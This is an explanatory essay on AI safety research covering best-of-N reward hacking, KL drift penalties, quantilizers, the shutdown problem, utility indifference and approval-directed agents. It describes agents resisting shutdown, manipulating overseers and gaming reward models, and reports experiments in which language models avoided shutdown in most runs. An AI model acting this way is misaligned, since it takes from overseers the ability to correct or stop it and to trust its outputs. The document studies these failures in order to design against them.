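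But N also determines how much computing power the method uses, and developers raise N to get better answers. At N = 1,000 the program would build the machines 63% of the time, and at N = 5,000 it would build them more than 99% of the time, making it a maximizer for practical purposes.

A safety filter doesn't necessarily help. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) considers a system that discards any output a learned filter rates as unsafe, then returns the remaining output that a reward model scores highest. In its example, the filter wrongly rates one unsafe output as safe, and the reward model wrongly scores that output above all others. The filter rates every other output correctly, so its average accuracy is high if the unsafe output is rare. But the system returns the unsafe output whenever it is among the samples drawn.

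Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyzed how quickly best-of-N goes wrong. They measured a reward model's error by its average squared difference from the true reward, over outputs from the base model. Best-of-N can raise the average of any non-negative quantity, including this squared error, by a factor of up to N. If the typical (root-mean-square) error is 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, the average error of the chosen outputs is therefore at most 0.05 × √N. This bound is 0.5 when N is 100, and reaches 1, the whole scale, when N is 400.

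Drawing more outputs also raises the chance that one of them is good. This gain outweighs the extra error only until N grows too large. Huang and colleagues proved that in some cases the loss does grow with √N. On a set of grade-school mathematics problems, they also found that the accuracy of best-of-N rose and then fell as N increased.

Their own method, InferenceTimePessimism, has one setting for the number of samples, N, and another that limits how far any output's probability can rise above its base probability. The second setting serves the same purpose as 1/q. When it is fixed, drawing more samples makes the method follow its target distribution more closely but doesn't raise the limit. They proved that the method's performance never falls below a set level, however large N becomes. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) also recommends pessimism, and reports that combining several reward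 models reduces the problem without eliminating it.

In November 2026, Khattar, Liu and colleagues tested best-of-N on simulated robots in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...*. A trained network proposed up to 75 short sequences of movements, and a physics simulator predicted the result of each and scored it for safety and progress. The researchers deliberately added errors to the scoring simulator. In some runs they added noise of about 10 centimeters to its predicted object positions. In others they made its robot arm respond too weakly or too strongly. They ran each of 60 tasks ten times for every setting.

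Across all 60 tasks, raising N from 1 to 75 still helped a little despite the errors. The rest of the table covers groups and tasks the researchers selected because the effect was strong there. The banana row is based on only ten runs for each value of N.

| Tasks | Error in the scoring | N | Completed safely | Broke a safety rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 60 | None | 1 → 75 | 43.8% → 49.8% | 10.3% → 4.5% |
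| All 60 | All three kinds, pooled | 1 → 75 | 43.8% → 47.0% | 10.3% → 9.1% |
| Hardest tasks near people | Arm too responsive | 30 → 75 | 82% → 70% | 10% → 18% |
| Easiest obstacle tasks | Arm too responsive | 30 → 50 | 34% → 14% | 4% → 16% |
| Placing a banana | Arm not responsive enough | 5 → 50 | 60% → 20% | 40% → 80% |

Khattar and colleagues also looked at why the robots made unsafe choices. They took saved decisions from the runs with noisy positions and applied a stricter rule that considered only movements the simulator predicted would be safe. The number of actually unsafe decisions still rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75. An overseer who could read the calculation would have approved every one of them, because the simulator's predictions were wrong.

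Milder selection helped. The researchers had the program choose a candidate at random, favoring high scores, instead of always taking the top one. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) had examined this method for language models. With 75 candidates and an arm that was too responsive, the method raised safe completion from 47.8% to 52.2% and cut violations from 9.5% to 7.2%. When the choice was almost completely random, most of the benefit of scoring disappeared. No single setting was best for every kind of error.

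These robots also choose more often than a quantilizer. They select a new movement every five steps, so a run of 200 steps involves 40 selections. As with the six-digit code, a limit on each selection provides very little protection over the whole run.

### Penalties for drifting from a base model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains a language model to earn high scores from a reward model. The usual penalty for drifting from the base model is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

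KL = Σ P(a) × ln(P(a) / B(a))

P(a) is the new model's probability of producing output a, and B(a) is the base model's. The KL divergence, measured in nats, averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, while a quantilizer limits the ratio itself for every action.

This difference matters a lot for rare disasters. A 0.1-quantilizer never multiplies a probability by more than ten, so its KL divergence is at most ln 10, or about 2.30 nats. But a model that only has to keep its KL divergence below 2.30 nats can concentrate its drift on one outcome. It could build the self-replicating machines 43% of the time, which is 43 times as often as the quantilizer would, and otherwise behave exactly like the base distribution. Its KL divergence would be only 2.29 nats.

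*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the reward as the sum of true utility and an error. The error is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. The paper proves that, in this case, a model can earn an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base model, while its true utility is no better than the base model's.

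Suppose the chance that an output's error exceeds t is 1/t³. A model could add at least 10 to its average reward by producing outputs with errors above 1,000 in 1% of cases, which gives a KL divergence from the original distribution of about 0.15 nats. It could get the same 10 by producing errors above a million in one case out of 100,000, with a divergence of only about 0.0003 nats. For the same gain, rarer and more extreme errors require less divergence. A quantilizer could not do this, because the second strategy multiplies the probability of those outputs by ten trillion.

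Quantilizers can still fail when the error in the reward is heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues also considered an agent that picks at random from all outputs with a reward above some threshold, which is equivalent to quantilizing with q equal to the base probability of reaching the threshold. If the error is independent of true utility and has a sufficiently heavier tail, then as the threshold rises, the average true utility of the chosen outputs falls back toward the base model's, because their high rewards come almost entirely from error. The quantilizer's bound on expected harm still holds.

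Kwa and colleagues proved a more favorable result for errors that are light-tailed and independent of true utility. If true utility is also light-tailed and has no upper limit, weakening the penalty can raise true utility without limit. They tested two open reward models on tens of thousands of texts, and the scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for texts with unusually high scores. A model that produced the highest-scoring one 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and gain less than 0.03 in average reward, which is too little to justify the divergence.

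Independence is a less reliable assumption. Leo Gao and colleagues had earlier found that training too hard against a reward model makes true performance worse, which shouldn't happen if errors are both light-tailed and independent. Kwa and colleagues think the errors probably depend on quality, so that the outputs a reward model overrates most tend to be bad ones. They conclude that the drift penalty alone can't explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example in which RLHF with such a penalty lowers the share of outputs that people would accept, even though the reward had seemed to predict acceptance during training.

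All these results take the base model as given. But people usually hope to stay close to trusted human behavior, which the base model only imitates. Cohen and colleagues, whose theorem concerned imitators in unfamiliar situations, showed how much this can matter in an experiment with the language model Mixtral. One copy of the model played a student and another played a teacher. The researchers trained the teacher to get cheerful replies, as rated by a small network that judges the sentiment of text, and gave it a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation.

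With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the sentiment network scored an empty reply as neutral, worth half the maximum reward. The teacher used much of its budget at the start to establish the silence. After a few empty turns, the base model assigned a high probability to more of them, so staying silent used almost none of the remaining budget. With 10 nats, the teacher fell silent only part of the time. Another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compared the transcripts and rated the base model's teaching above the 10-nat teacher's 84.7% of the time and above the 20-nat teacher's 88.7% of the time.

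A budget of 10 nats is enough to turn a behavior with a probability of about 1 in 22,000 into a certainty. Cohen and colleagues doubted that even 1 in 22,000 real conversations contained a teacher who kept answering with silence. As in their theorem, the imitator had given too much probability to a simple but strange pattern. They also found that longer conversations with the same total budget had at least as high a proportion of empty replies, although the average drift per word was lower. They advise developers to monitor the total drift.

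A quantilizer with a learned base distribution would have the same weakness. Even if no person would ever build self-replicating machines to paint a car, and the 0.1% in the example reflects only an imitator's uncertainty about what people might do, the quantilizer would still build them 1% of the time.

Cohen and colleagues suggested a more cautious imitator as the base. It considers every sufficiently plausible model of the people it is imitating, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those models gives it. If the correct model is among them, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the people do, so a KL limit relative to the imitator is at least as strict as one relative to the people themselves. The lowest probabilities may add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the agent asks for help. When the models disagree completely,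 it always asks. Nobody knows how to compute such an imitator efficiently. Cohen and colleagues thought a group of separately trained models might approximate it, but were reluctant to rely on such a group where a catastrophe was possible.

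## Rewriting the utility function so that the agent accepts shutdown

Limiting how hard an agent tries does not make it accept shutdown. A quantilizer's highest-scoring plans may include some that keep people away from the off switch, and it will sometimes choose one. Researchers at MIRI looked for a utility function that would give an agent no reason to resist shutdown.

Arbital's *Utility indifference* explains why adding a shutdown routine to the agent's code isn't enough. Suppose the agent makes paperclips and can edit its own program. If it still searches for ways to make paperclips, and correctly predicts that shutting down will mean fewer of them, it will delete the routine. The programmers have to change the agent's goal so that it would add the routine itself if it noticed the routine was missing.

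Soares and colleagues also rejected adding penalties for deceiving people or blocking the button. An agent with a reason to deceive its programmers would look for methods that the penalty's definition of deception didn't cover. They compared adding such penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by installing a refrigerating element next to the heating coil.

### The shutdown problem

"Corrigibility" (2015) studies an agent with a shutdown button over three time steps. The agent takes a first action, observes whether the programmers have pressed the button, and then takes a second action.

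The programmers have written two utility functions. The normal one, U_N, is their first attempt at describing what they want, and it may contain mistakes. The other, U_S, rewards shutting down safely. The shutdown problem is to combine them into one function that meets five conditions:

1. The agent shuts down if the programmers press the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent them from pressing it.
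3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to get someone else to press it.
4. It builds other agents, including its own successors, only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it maximizes U_N.

The obvious combination uses U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does. An agent with this function will shut down when it should, but its behavior before anyone presses the button depends on how much it values shutdown compared with continuing.

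Suppose continuing is worth 10 and the programmers press the button half the time. The agent can give up 1 unit of normal utility to change that probability, perhaps by lying to them.

| Value of shutdown | What the agent does | Chance of a press | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Leaves the button alone | 0.5 | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 3 = 6.5 |
| 3 | Pays 1 to make a press less likely | 0.1 | 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 3 = 8.4 |
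| 20 | Leaves the button alone | 0.5 | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 15 |
| 20 | Pays 1 to make a press more likely | 0.9 | 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 20 = 18.9 |

The paper's first theorem shows that an agent that values shutdown little enough will take any given action that makes a press of the shutdown button less likely, even if the action otherwise lowers its utility. In the example, the agent does this when shutdown is worth less than 7.75. The second theorem covers an agent that values shutdown so much that it tries to cause a press, which happens in the example when shutdown is worth more than 10.25.

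If an agent whose utility function favors shutdown can't reach the shutdown button, it might do something terrible to frighten the programmers into pressing it.

The agent leaves the button alone if the value assigned to shutdown is between 7.75 and 10.25. This range shrinks as the penalty for manipulation gets smaller. If the penalty for changing the probability were only 0.1, the range would be 9.775 to 10.025, and with no penalty, only a value of exactly 10 would work. The programmers couldn't set that value in advance, because it changes with the agent's prospects. If the agent won a lottery, continuing would be worth more and it would start to protect itself, while after a setback it would want somebody to press the button.

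### The indifference correction

Armstrong's solution was to have the agent calculate the balancing value itself. This is called utility indifference, and Arbital describes his report on it as the first technical proposal for any part of corrigibility. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyze, the agent still gets U_N if nobody presses the button. If somebody does, it gets U_S plus a correction that depends on its first action, a₁:

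f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press; a₁] − E[U_S | press; a₁]

The vertical bar means "given that". The first term gives the agent the utility it would have expected if nobody had pressed the button, and the second cancels the utility it expects from shutdown. The agent's expected utility is therefore always the same whether or not the button is pressed.

Suppose continuing is worth 10 to the agent and shutdown is worth 3. The correction adds 10 − 3 = 7 to the value of shutdown, so the agent expects 10 whatever the chance of a press. If it gives up 1 unit of utility to make a press less likely, continuing is worth only 9 and the correction falls to 6, so it expects 9. If shutdown is worth 20, the correction is −10, and giving up 1 to cause a press also lowers the agent's expected utility from 10 to 9. The agent therefore won't give up any utility to change the probability of a press in either direction.

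The agent also still shuts down properly. By the time it chooses its second action, the correction is a fixed number, and adding the same number to every option does not change which one is best.

Utility indifference adds a correction to the agent's goal, so it needs a goal that people have written and can edit. The agent must also compute expected utilities, because the correction is made up of them. But nobody has to read a score while the agent is running. The overseers only have to press a button, and they can do so for any reason, such as seeing the agent start to build self-replicating machines.

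Programmers still face some of the difficulty of reading the agent's utility calculations, but at the design stage. They have to define "the button" and "shut down" in terms of the agent's own model of the world, and the function they edit has to be the one that drives its actions.

### What indifference leaves unsolved

The correction fails the fourth condition. Suppose the agent is writing software for heavy machinery on a building site. Writing software that obeys the shutdown button would lower the agent's normal utility by 0.01. Without that software, pressing the button would leave the machines running, an outcome with a U_S value of −1,000.

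| Software | Continuing | U_S after a press | Correction | Total after a press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys the button | 9.99 | 3 | 6.99 | 9.99 |
| Ignores the button | 10 | −1,000 | 1,010 | 10 |

The agent chooses the software that ignores the button because the correction fully compensates for the result, however bad it would be under U_S. Soares and colleagues thought this would be hard to fix because the compensation is central to how indifference works.

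The second flaw is an incentive to "manage the news". Suppose the agent gets a utility of 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches the coin, it expects 5. But it could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so the expected utility given no press would be 10. The correction would give the agent the same 10 after tails, so it builds the arm.

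An agent that couldn't build an arm might commit to doing something destructive whenever it had bad luck, so that the programmers would press the shutdown button. Soares and colleagues thought a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might fix this.

They also pointed out that U_S would be hard to write. An agent halfway through constructing a building might endanger people if it stopped its machinery at once. If it first took down everything it had built, parts of the agent would have to keep running for days.

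Arbital discusses several other attempts, one of which gives fixed weights to whether the button is pressed, such as 75% for no press and 25% for a press, whatever the real probability. An agent with this rule could buy a lottery ticket and arrange for the button to be pressed unless the ticket won. If the button isn't pressed, the ticket has certainly won, so the agent would calculate as if it had a 75% chance of winning.

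Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor suggested using the real probability of the button press and looking for an action that is still best after the agent accounts for the action's effect on that probability. Sometimes no such action exists. Their full proposal has the agent treat the press as if something outside its control had caused it, but an agent that ignores real correlations might conclude that the actual world is nearly impossible.

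Laurent Orseau and Armstrong had more success with a narrower problem, whether a reinforcement learning agent that can't modify itself would learn to avoid interruptions. A Q-learner, one common type, doesn't learn this because it values each situation by the best it could do next, and an interruption doesn't lower that value. Another type, SARSA, learns from what actually happened next and may start to avoid places where people interrupt it, although a small change to the algorithm prevents this. These agents don't need a written utility function with a correction term, but the result doesn't cover whether an agent would preserve its shutdown button when it builds a successor.

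### A forecast or a simplification

In 2024 the AI safety researcher Max Harms criticized the 2015 paper for assuming an explicit utility function that people could change. He thought this assumption suited symbolic AI, in which programmers write out a system's knowledge and goals, but fit modern machine learning badly. He also objected that U_N and U_S describe states of the world and leave out the agent's relationship with the people it serves. Harms would train an agent to have corrigibility as its only goal. Wilbin, who interviewed him, reports Harms as saying that essentially no empirical work has followed.

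Soares and colleagues called their model small and formalized, and did not present it as a design. They didn't expect to attach such buttons to real agents, and they said it was unrealistic to assume that programmers already have U_S. They thought the framework eventually used to represent corrigible reasoning would probably "look nothing like" theirs and might not involve maximizing utility at all.

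MIRI's researchers also knew that people could not inspect every kind of AI. Bostrom and Yudkowsky, in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2014), imagine a bank whose software rejects black mortgage applicants although it is not given their race. An auditor might discover that the software is relying on applicants' addresses if it uses decision trees or Bayesian networks, but finding the reason may be nearly impossible if it is a complicated neural network. MIRI's *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* (2013) warns that many of the most powerful AI methods are among the least transparent.

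But in the same chapter, Bostrom and Yudkowsky suggest that people might inspect a general AI's design to verify that it was searching for ethical solutions, even if they couldn't predict which solution it would find. The evidence fits a group that knew an AI might not have explicit goals and hoped somebody would build one that did.

MIRI later emphasized the difficulty more. Yudkowsky's 2022 list of dangers, *AGI Ruin*, describes corrigibility as "anti-natural to consequentialist reasoning", meaning that it conflicts with choosing actions for their results. He claimed that people were not on course to solve the problems on the list in time, but not that any of them was impossible to solve.

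*Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), addressed the kind of criticism Harms made. According to a footnote, the model was never meant to imply that real AIs would have utility functions that programmers could set as they liked. The footnote compares the model to a textbook exercise about a perfect sphere rolling down a frictionless slope, on the grounds that someone who can't solve the exercise will have even more trouble with a real ball.

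MIRI had run workshops on the problem with mathematicians, including an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medalist, but nobody had found a really good solution. The page describes the focus on shutdown as somewhat regrettable. MIRI had wanted to know how an agent could learn one more fact about its goal from people without manipulating them or removing the mechanism that lets it learn. "Preference-learning problem" would have been a better name for the problem.

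The comparison with physics works well for the incentive to resist shutdown, which doesn't depend on where the goal is stored, but less well for the proposed repair. The physics exercise still has a ball and a slope after friction is added, but a network with a learned goal may have no function to which anyone could add a correction. MIRI answers that a formula would still be useful as a training target. People who know the general rule for addition can design better training examples than people who know only that 2 + 7 = 9. That seems right, but programmers would then have to train the network to be indifferent and test whether it is, instead of just writing indifference in.

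Readers of *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, a LessWrong post that reprints the 2025 material, disagreed about whether the exercise was the right one. One called von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory a dead end for this purpose, because it ignores the cost of computation and doesn't describe humans, companies or language models well. Another compared it to Newton's theory of gravity, which is still useful although it isn't the final theory. A third replied that physicists know when Newton's theory fails, but nobody has a simple rule for when people and animals will depart from utility maximization, which they do routinely.

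### The incentive without an explicit function

*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) restates the difficulty in terms of an agent's preferences, so the argument applies even to agents with no utility function in their program. Thornley proves that agents meeting some innocent-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause a button press, even when they must give something up to do so. One condition is that the agent's preferences don't run in a circle like those in the pizza example. Another is that the agent cares about what happens after the press and not about whether it interfered with the button.

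Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, doubts that the theorem shows much about catastrophes. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an agent might prefer to keep running until somebody asks it to stop. As in the off-switch game, the request is evidence that continuing would be harmful, and an agent that cares about people's wishes would also dislike ignoring it. Thorstad concludes that the theorem supports fears of catastrophe only if we also assume that the agent will care very little about what people want.

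Thorstad makes a similar objection to an argument about learned goals by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár. They assume that a trained agent is equally likely to have learned any reward function that fits its training. For each function that favors shutdown in a new situation, they can swap two rewards to construct others that favor staying on, so they conclude that shutdown is unlikely. Thorstad objects that trained systems generalize. A model that wouldn't steal a garden snake probably wouldn't steal an albino one either, even if it had never encountered one in training.

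Experiments on language models have not settled the matter. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of mathematics problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. Three of the most capable, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. Instructing the models to allow shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3, 0% for GPT-5 and 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over everything else reduced its rate to 2%. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that three leading models completely stopped resisting once the instructions explained how to comply.

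These results suggest that much of the resistance came from unclear or conflicting instructions. But a researcher at Palisade Research, where the experiment took place, argued in the comments on *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* that confusion did not explain all of the resistance. Resistance increased when the team moved the instructions from the user's message to the developer's, and harder problems made almost no difference. No model could have caused serious harm by continuing, so the experiment does not test the case that worries MIRI most.

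*What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* suggests why a utility function may be the wrong tool. People want an agent that refuses to spend resources on either causing or preventing the shutdown button being pressed. An agent that consistently behaves this way seems to have incomplete preferences, meaning that it neither prefers one outcome to the other nor regards them as equally good. If it regarded them as equally good, a tiny bonus for either would make it prefer that one. A utility function can't represent incomplete preferences because it gives every outcome a number, so any two outcomes must be either ranked or equally good.

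Thornley proposed building agents that have preferences only between futures of the same length. Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained neural networks to behave this way in small grid worlds, where an agent collects coins and can press a button to delay its shutdown. The networks learned to choose at random between short and long runs, and to collect nearly as many coins as possible in each.

Thorstad objects that this wastes opportunities. Suppose a run lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses the button. The trained agent will choose the short run about half the time, however many coins it could collect in the long one. That loss is hard to avoid, because an agent that always chose the long run to collect more coins would have a reason to avoid shutdown.

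### Later designs with explicit utilities

Other researchers have kept the written utility function and tried to repair it. Holtman tested a new correction in a simulated car factory. At each step, the agent can build ten petrol cars, worth 2 each, or ten electric cars, worth 1 each. After six steps, people press a button to stop petrol production, and any new petrol car then counts as −2. The agent can give up one car's worth of production to lobby for a later press. If this delays the press by a full step, the agent loses 2 now and gains 10 later, so an ordinary utility maximizer lobbies.

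When the button is pressed, Holtman's agent calculates how much its future would be worth under the old goal and under the new one, and receives the difference. In the simulations, it never lobbied at any of five levels of lobbying power. But it planned as if nobody would press the button. Given the chance to build a better petrol line, it stopped production to do so just before the button was pressed, and never used the line.

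Holtman partly blames the 2015 paper's model for the failure of the fourth condition. In that model, the utility function lies outside the world, where nothing can change it, so the agent has no reason to protect it. Holtman put the function inside the simulated world, and the agent usually protected all of it, including the part that takes effect after a button press. But the agent still let its equipment for making electric cars break down. He therefore added a sixth condition, which requires the agent to maintain whatever it will need after a press, and a penalty of 10,000 for violating it.

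With this penalty, the agent gave a second petrol line a working stop signal. It would not have done this for a line that made only petrol engines, because the shutdown function counts finished cars. Holtman assumes that advanced agents will usually have their own reasons to control the agents they build, and the claim to meet all five original conditions depends partly on this assumption.

The agent could also be bribed to delete its correction. In one simulation, a cat offered it extra petrol cars for doing so, and the agent refused four cars but accepted six. A penalty of 10,000 for changing its own reward function raised the number of cars needed to about 5,006, but Holtman warned that an agent with a very high penalty might spend enormous resources on protecting itself from meteorites. The simulated agent also had perfect knowledge of its world, which no real agent would have.

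*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes another way to modify a goal. The method meets every condition except the fourth, for which the paper offers an extension, and it works for agents that learn without a model of the world. *The Veto Variable* (2026) still cites the 2015 paper for the view that nobody knows how to build an agent that is stably indifferent to correction.

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi drops indifference and makes obedience worth more than the task. He first proves that maximizing a single ordinary reward can't meet all five conditions in every environment with an off switch, a way to tamper with the reward, and disasters that the reward wrongly scores as good. His agent instead has five separate utility terms. The weights below are made-up examples for a task worth between −10 and 10.

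| Term | What it rewards | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | Waiting for approval before acting | 90 |
| Switch access | Leaving the off switch as usable as it was | 60 |
| Truthfulness | Making only true statements | 50 |
| Low impact | Leaving other goals as achievable as before | 45 |
| Task | Doing the job | 1 |

Deference is worth +1 for waiting and −1 for acting without approval, so acting without approval lowers the agent's total by 180 points. The most it could gain from truthfulness, low impact and the task is 100 + 45 + 20 = 165, so it always waits. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) takes a related approach, treating shutdown as an emergency stop whose utility doesn't depend on the task. In a non-Archimedean utility, no amount of a lesser good can add up to a greater one, so designers wouldn't need to choose large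 enough weights.

Nayebi's agent needs a person to approve every action. Like the human in the off-switch game, that person must understand the actions but never sees the scores. The programmers must write the five terms or train networks to estimate them, and keep them separate. Nayebi contrasts this with RLHF, which merges everything people want into one learned score. He says his framework is not a ready-made solution for current language models.

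He also proves an upper limit on the probability that the agent fails over many steps if its terms are slightly wrong. The proof's conditions on the weights can hold only if the agent values a reward one step ahead at less than a ninth of the same reward now. The limit then grows more than ninefold with each extra step, so unless the errors are extremely small, it soon exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing.

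### What an audit could establish

Even an agent with safe goals might lose them if an attacker rewrote its code. Nayebi proves that no general method can examine an arbitrary agent after such an attack and determine whether it would ever violate corrigibility. His proof uses the halting problem, which is the problem of predicting whether any given program will eventually stop. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in every case. An agent could behave well while it runs some program in the background, then disable its off switch if that program ever stops. A method that could always tell whether such agents were safe would also solve the halting problem.

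The theorem rules out a test that works for every agent over an unlimited time, even if the auditor can read every line of the agent's code, including its utility function. Particular agents may still be provably safe, and designers can restrict themselves to those.

Nayebi proves that an auditor can check whether an agent is safe over a fixed number of steps, in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The agent's owner could prove the result without revealing the agent's weights or its users' data, so the auditor would learn only "safe" or "unsafe". But the check requires a description of the environment as well as the agent, and a verdict of "safe" for 1,000 steps doesn't rule out unsafe behavior on the next step.

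## Judging actions without reading a utility calculation

Christiano wanted an agent that would accept correction without needing a special term in its utility function or an auditor to check that the term was still there. People would train the agent to take the actions they approve of, so nobody would have to write or read a utility function. Since people want to be able to switch their machines off, the agent would learn to allow this along with everything else they want from it.

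### Approval-directed agents

In Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, Christiano describes an agent, Arthur, and his overseer, Hugh. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if Hugh considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh rarely has to actually rate anything, so he can oversee many agents at once. The Hugh that Arthur imagines can have plenty of time, powerful computers and many assistants.

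Arthur picks the action with the highest score, as an expected-utility maximizer does, but each score is a prediction of Hugh's opinion of that action. If Hugh asked for one pink car, Arthur would give a very low score to building self-replicating machines, because Hugh would be horrified by them. Nobody would need to think of a penalty for such machines in advance.

Christiano expected shutdown to work the same way. In his 2017 post *Corrigibility*, he argues that when the overseer presses the button, such an agent turns off because the overseer wants it to. It doesn't have to treat the press as evidence about its goal, as the agent in the off-switch game does, and it doesn't need a correction term to balance its incentives. Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction* applies this idea to the agent that might take its user's brain apart to learn what the user wants. The user would obviously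 reject that plan, so the agent wouldn't carry it out, even if it could learn a lot by doing so.

An agent that only sought high ratings might brainwash Hugh into giving them. Arthur instead judges the plan by what Hugh would think of it now, before any brainwashing, and Hugh would hate it. Byrnes (2026), in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, compares this to human pride. A man who prides himself on his honesty won't usually trick someone he admires into thinking him honest, because he can imagine that person's disgust at the trick. Byrnes thinks this shows that an AI could work this way and still be powerfully intelligent, but he has no plan for building one.

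Christiano later used the term "act-based agents", which he credited to Yudkowsky, for a wider group that also includes agents that imitate people or learn their short-term preferences. He thought all of them would tolerate errors well. If an agent pursues long-term values slightly different from its overseer's, the two become adversaries. But an agent with a rough idea of what its overseer wants right now still knows the overseer would like that idea to improve, so it will help improve it. Arbital's post on act-based agents compares the behaviors that are good enough to a huge crater, where all of them eventually lead to the right behavior at the center.

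The drawback is that the agent has only as much foresight as its overseer. In chess, an agent called Arthur would play the moves that Hugh, his overseer, thinks are good. Christiano thought people could keep up with an AI if they had help from other AI systems and could spend a few days on a decision that the AI makes in seconds.

### The pseudo-genie

Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about this in comments on Arbital around the end of 2015. Yudkowsky favored the Task AGI, which they called a "genie". Christiano thought it would soon become impractical because it needs a person for every medium- or long-term decision.

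Arbital's page on Task AGI describes an alternative called the "pseudo-genie". Developers start with a genie that behaves safely when people are involved. Wherever the genie would consult a person, the pseudo-genie does so only with a small probability. Otherwise, it predicts the person's answer and acts as if the person had given it.

Christiano's weak claim was that the pseudo-genie would fail catastrophically only if it made an inaccurate prediction or if the original genie would also have failed. His strong claim was that if people behaved sensibly and the original genie was safe, the pseudo-genie could fail catastrophically only if it made an obviously and badly wrong prediction. He set aside the possibility that the AI might make strange predictions because it thought it was in a simulation.

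Yudkowsky had already objected that an approval-directed agent could cause a disaster without making a wrong prediction. Its search might find a proposal that would lead people who read it to "approve something extreme by mistake." The agent would correctly predict their approval, carry out the proposal, and kill them.

This doesn't refute the weak claim, because a genie that put the same proposal to a real person would get the same mistaken approval. Christiano replied that he was arguing only that an AI that works well with a lot of human involvement could be converted into one that works well with very little. But his argument requires a safe genie to convert, and Yudkowsky's objection applies to that genie too.

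Yudkowsky (2015) largely accepted the weak claim, but noted that someone who hadn't lived through the previous 99 questions might answer the hundredth differently. He also expected that most genies worth building couldn't reliably predict people at the most critical moments.

He had more doubts about the strong claim. In his example, a person can see inside ten barrels and the AI can't. The first nine hold red balls, so the AI reasonably predicts that the person will call the tenth red as well, but the tenth holds white balls. The mistake looks absurd to the person, although nothing in the AI's evidence suggested another answer.

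Small errors might also add up. Suppose, to put numbers on another of Yudkowsky's examples, that a person would raise a vital objection in a random 1% of rounds. A pseudo-genie that always predicts the most likely answer will be right 99% of the time but will never predict the objection. Over 100 rounds, a real person would have a 63% chance of objecting at least once. If the pseudo-genie consults someone in 1% of rounds, the chance that it hears the objection during those 100 rounds is about 1%. It could avoid this problem by drawing its predicted answers at random, in proportion to their probabilities, provided it had learned how often people object.

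Yudkowsky compared the whole problem to building a space shuttle, where one O-ring at the wrong temperature can destroy the shuttle. He suspected Christiano didn't share his sense that enough minor flaws add up to certain death.

### Which preferences are easy to predict

They also disagreed about what would be easy for an AI to learn. Yudkowsky thought some parts of human preference were far easier to learn than others. For example, a conservative, low-impact genie might make a burrito safely even if it couldn't predict what people would think in the long run about AIs making burritos.

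Christiano doubted that an AI could follow an instruction like "do no harm" without predicting what its user would call harm. But he thought the predictions that prevent catastrophes were easy, since an AI doesn't need a subtle understanding of people to know that they won't give instructions that predictably get them killed. He expected most other errors to be regrettable but not malignant, because the AI would still be trying to do what people wanted.

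According to Christiano, Yudkowsky worried that an AI might learn that people approve of whatever maximizes expected utility, fill in a slightly wrong utility function, and kill its users because that function favored killing them. Christiano answered that this would be a comically bad prediction of what people approve of. Yudkowsky thought the prediction might seem comically bad only to other humans. In 2017 Christiano replied that judging whether a given plan misleads someone is objectively easier than inventing a plan that misleads them.

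Ryan Carey suggested in a comment that the answer depends on whether the agent samples from the kinds of things people do, as a quantilizer might, or searches for the action with the highest predicted approval. A search may find a catastrophic action that the agent's model overrates. Christiano had similarly conceded that, although he thought an AI could learn to recognize most instructions that people would strongly object to, this might fail if something optimized plans to get past the classifier. He said such optimization should never happen.

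### What the overseer has to know

Arthur imagines a Hugh who can think for as long as he needs. Arbital's *Safe AI from question-answering* explains that if this deliberation is very long, nobody can run it, so nobody can test whether its answers are sensible or use it to produce training examples. Christiano came to prefer training on judgments that people actually make, with help from existing AI systems.

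Christiano thought judging actions would demand much less of people than judging whole futures. Suppose an AI has to choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. To reward the right choice, its overseer only has to work out which box is more likely to contain the diamond given the AI's evidence, not where the diamond actually is. In general, he wrote, the overseer needs to know everything the AI knows "and nothing more".

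Hugh's extra knowledge can even cause trouble. In another of his examples, Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh always gives 1 to the best action and 0 to the rest, Arthur expects a rating of 0.99 for driving across and 0.01 for staying off, so he drives. Hugh could prevent this by giving a terrible rating to driving onto a bad bridge, or by rating the decision on what Arthur knew, which requires some access to Arthur's thinking.

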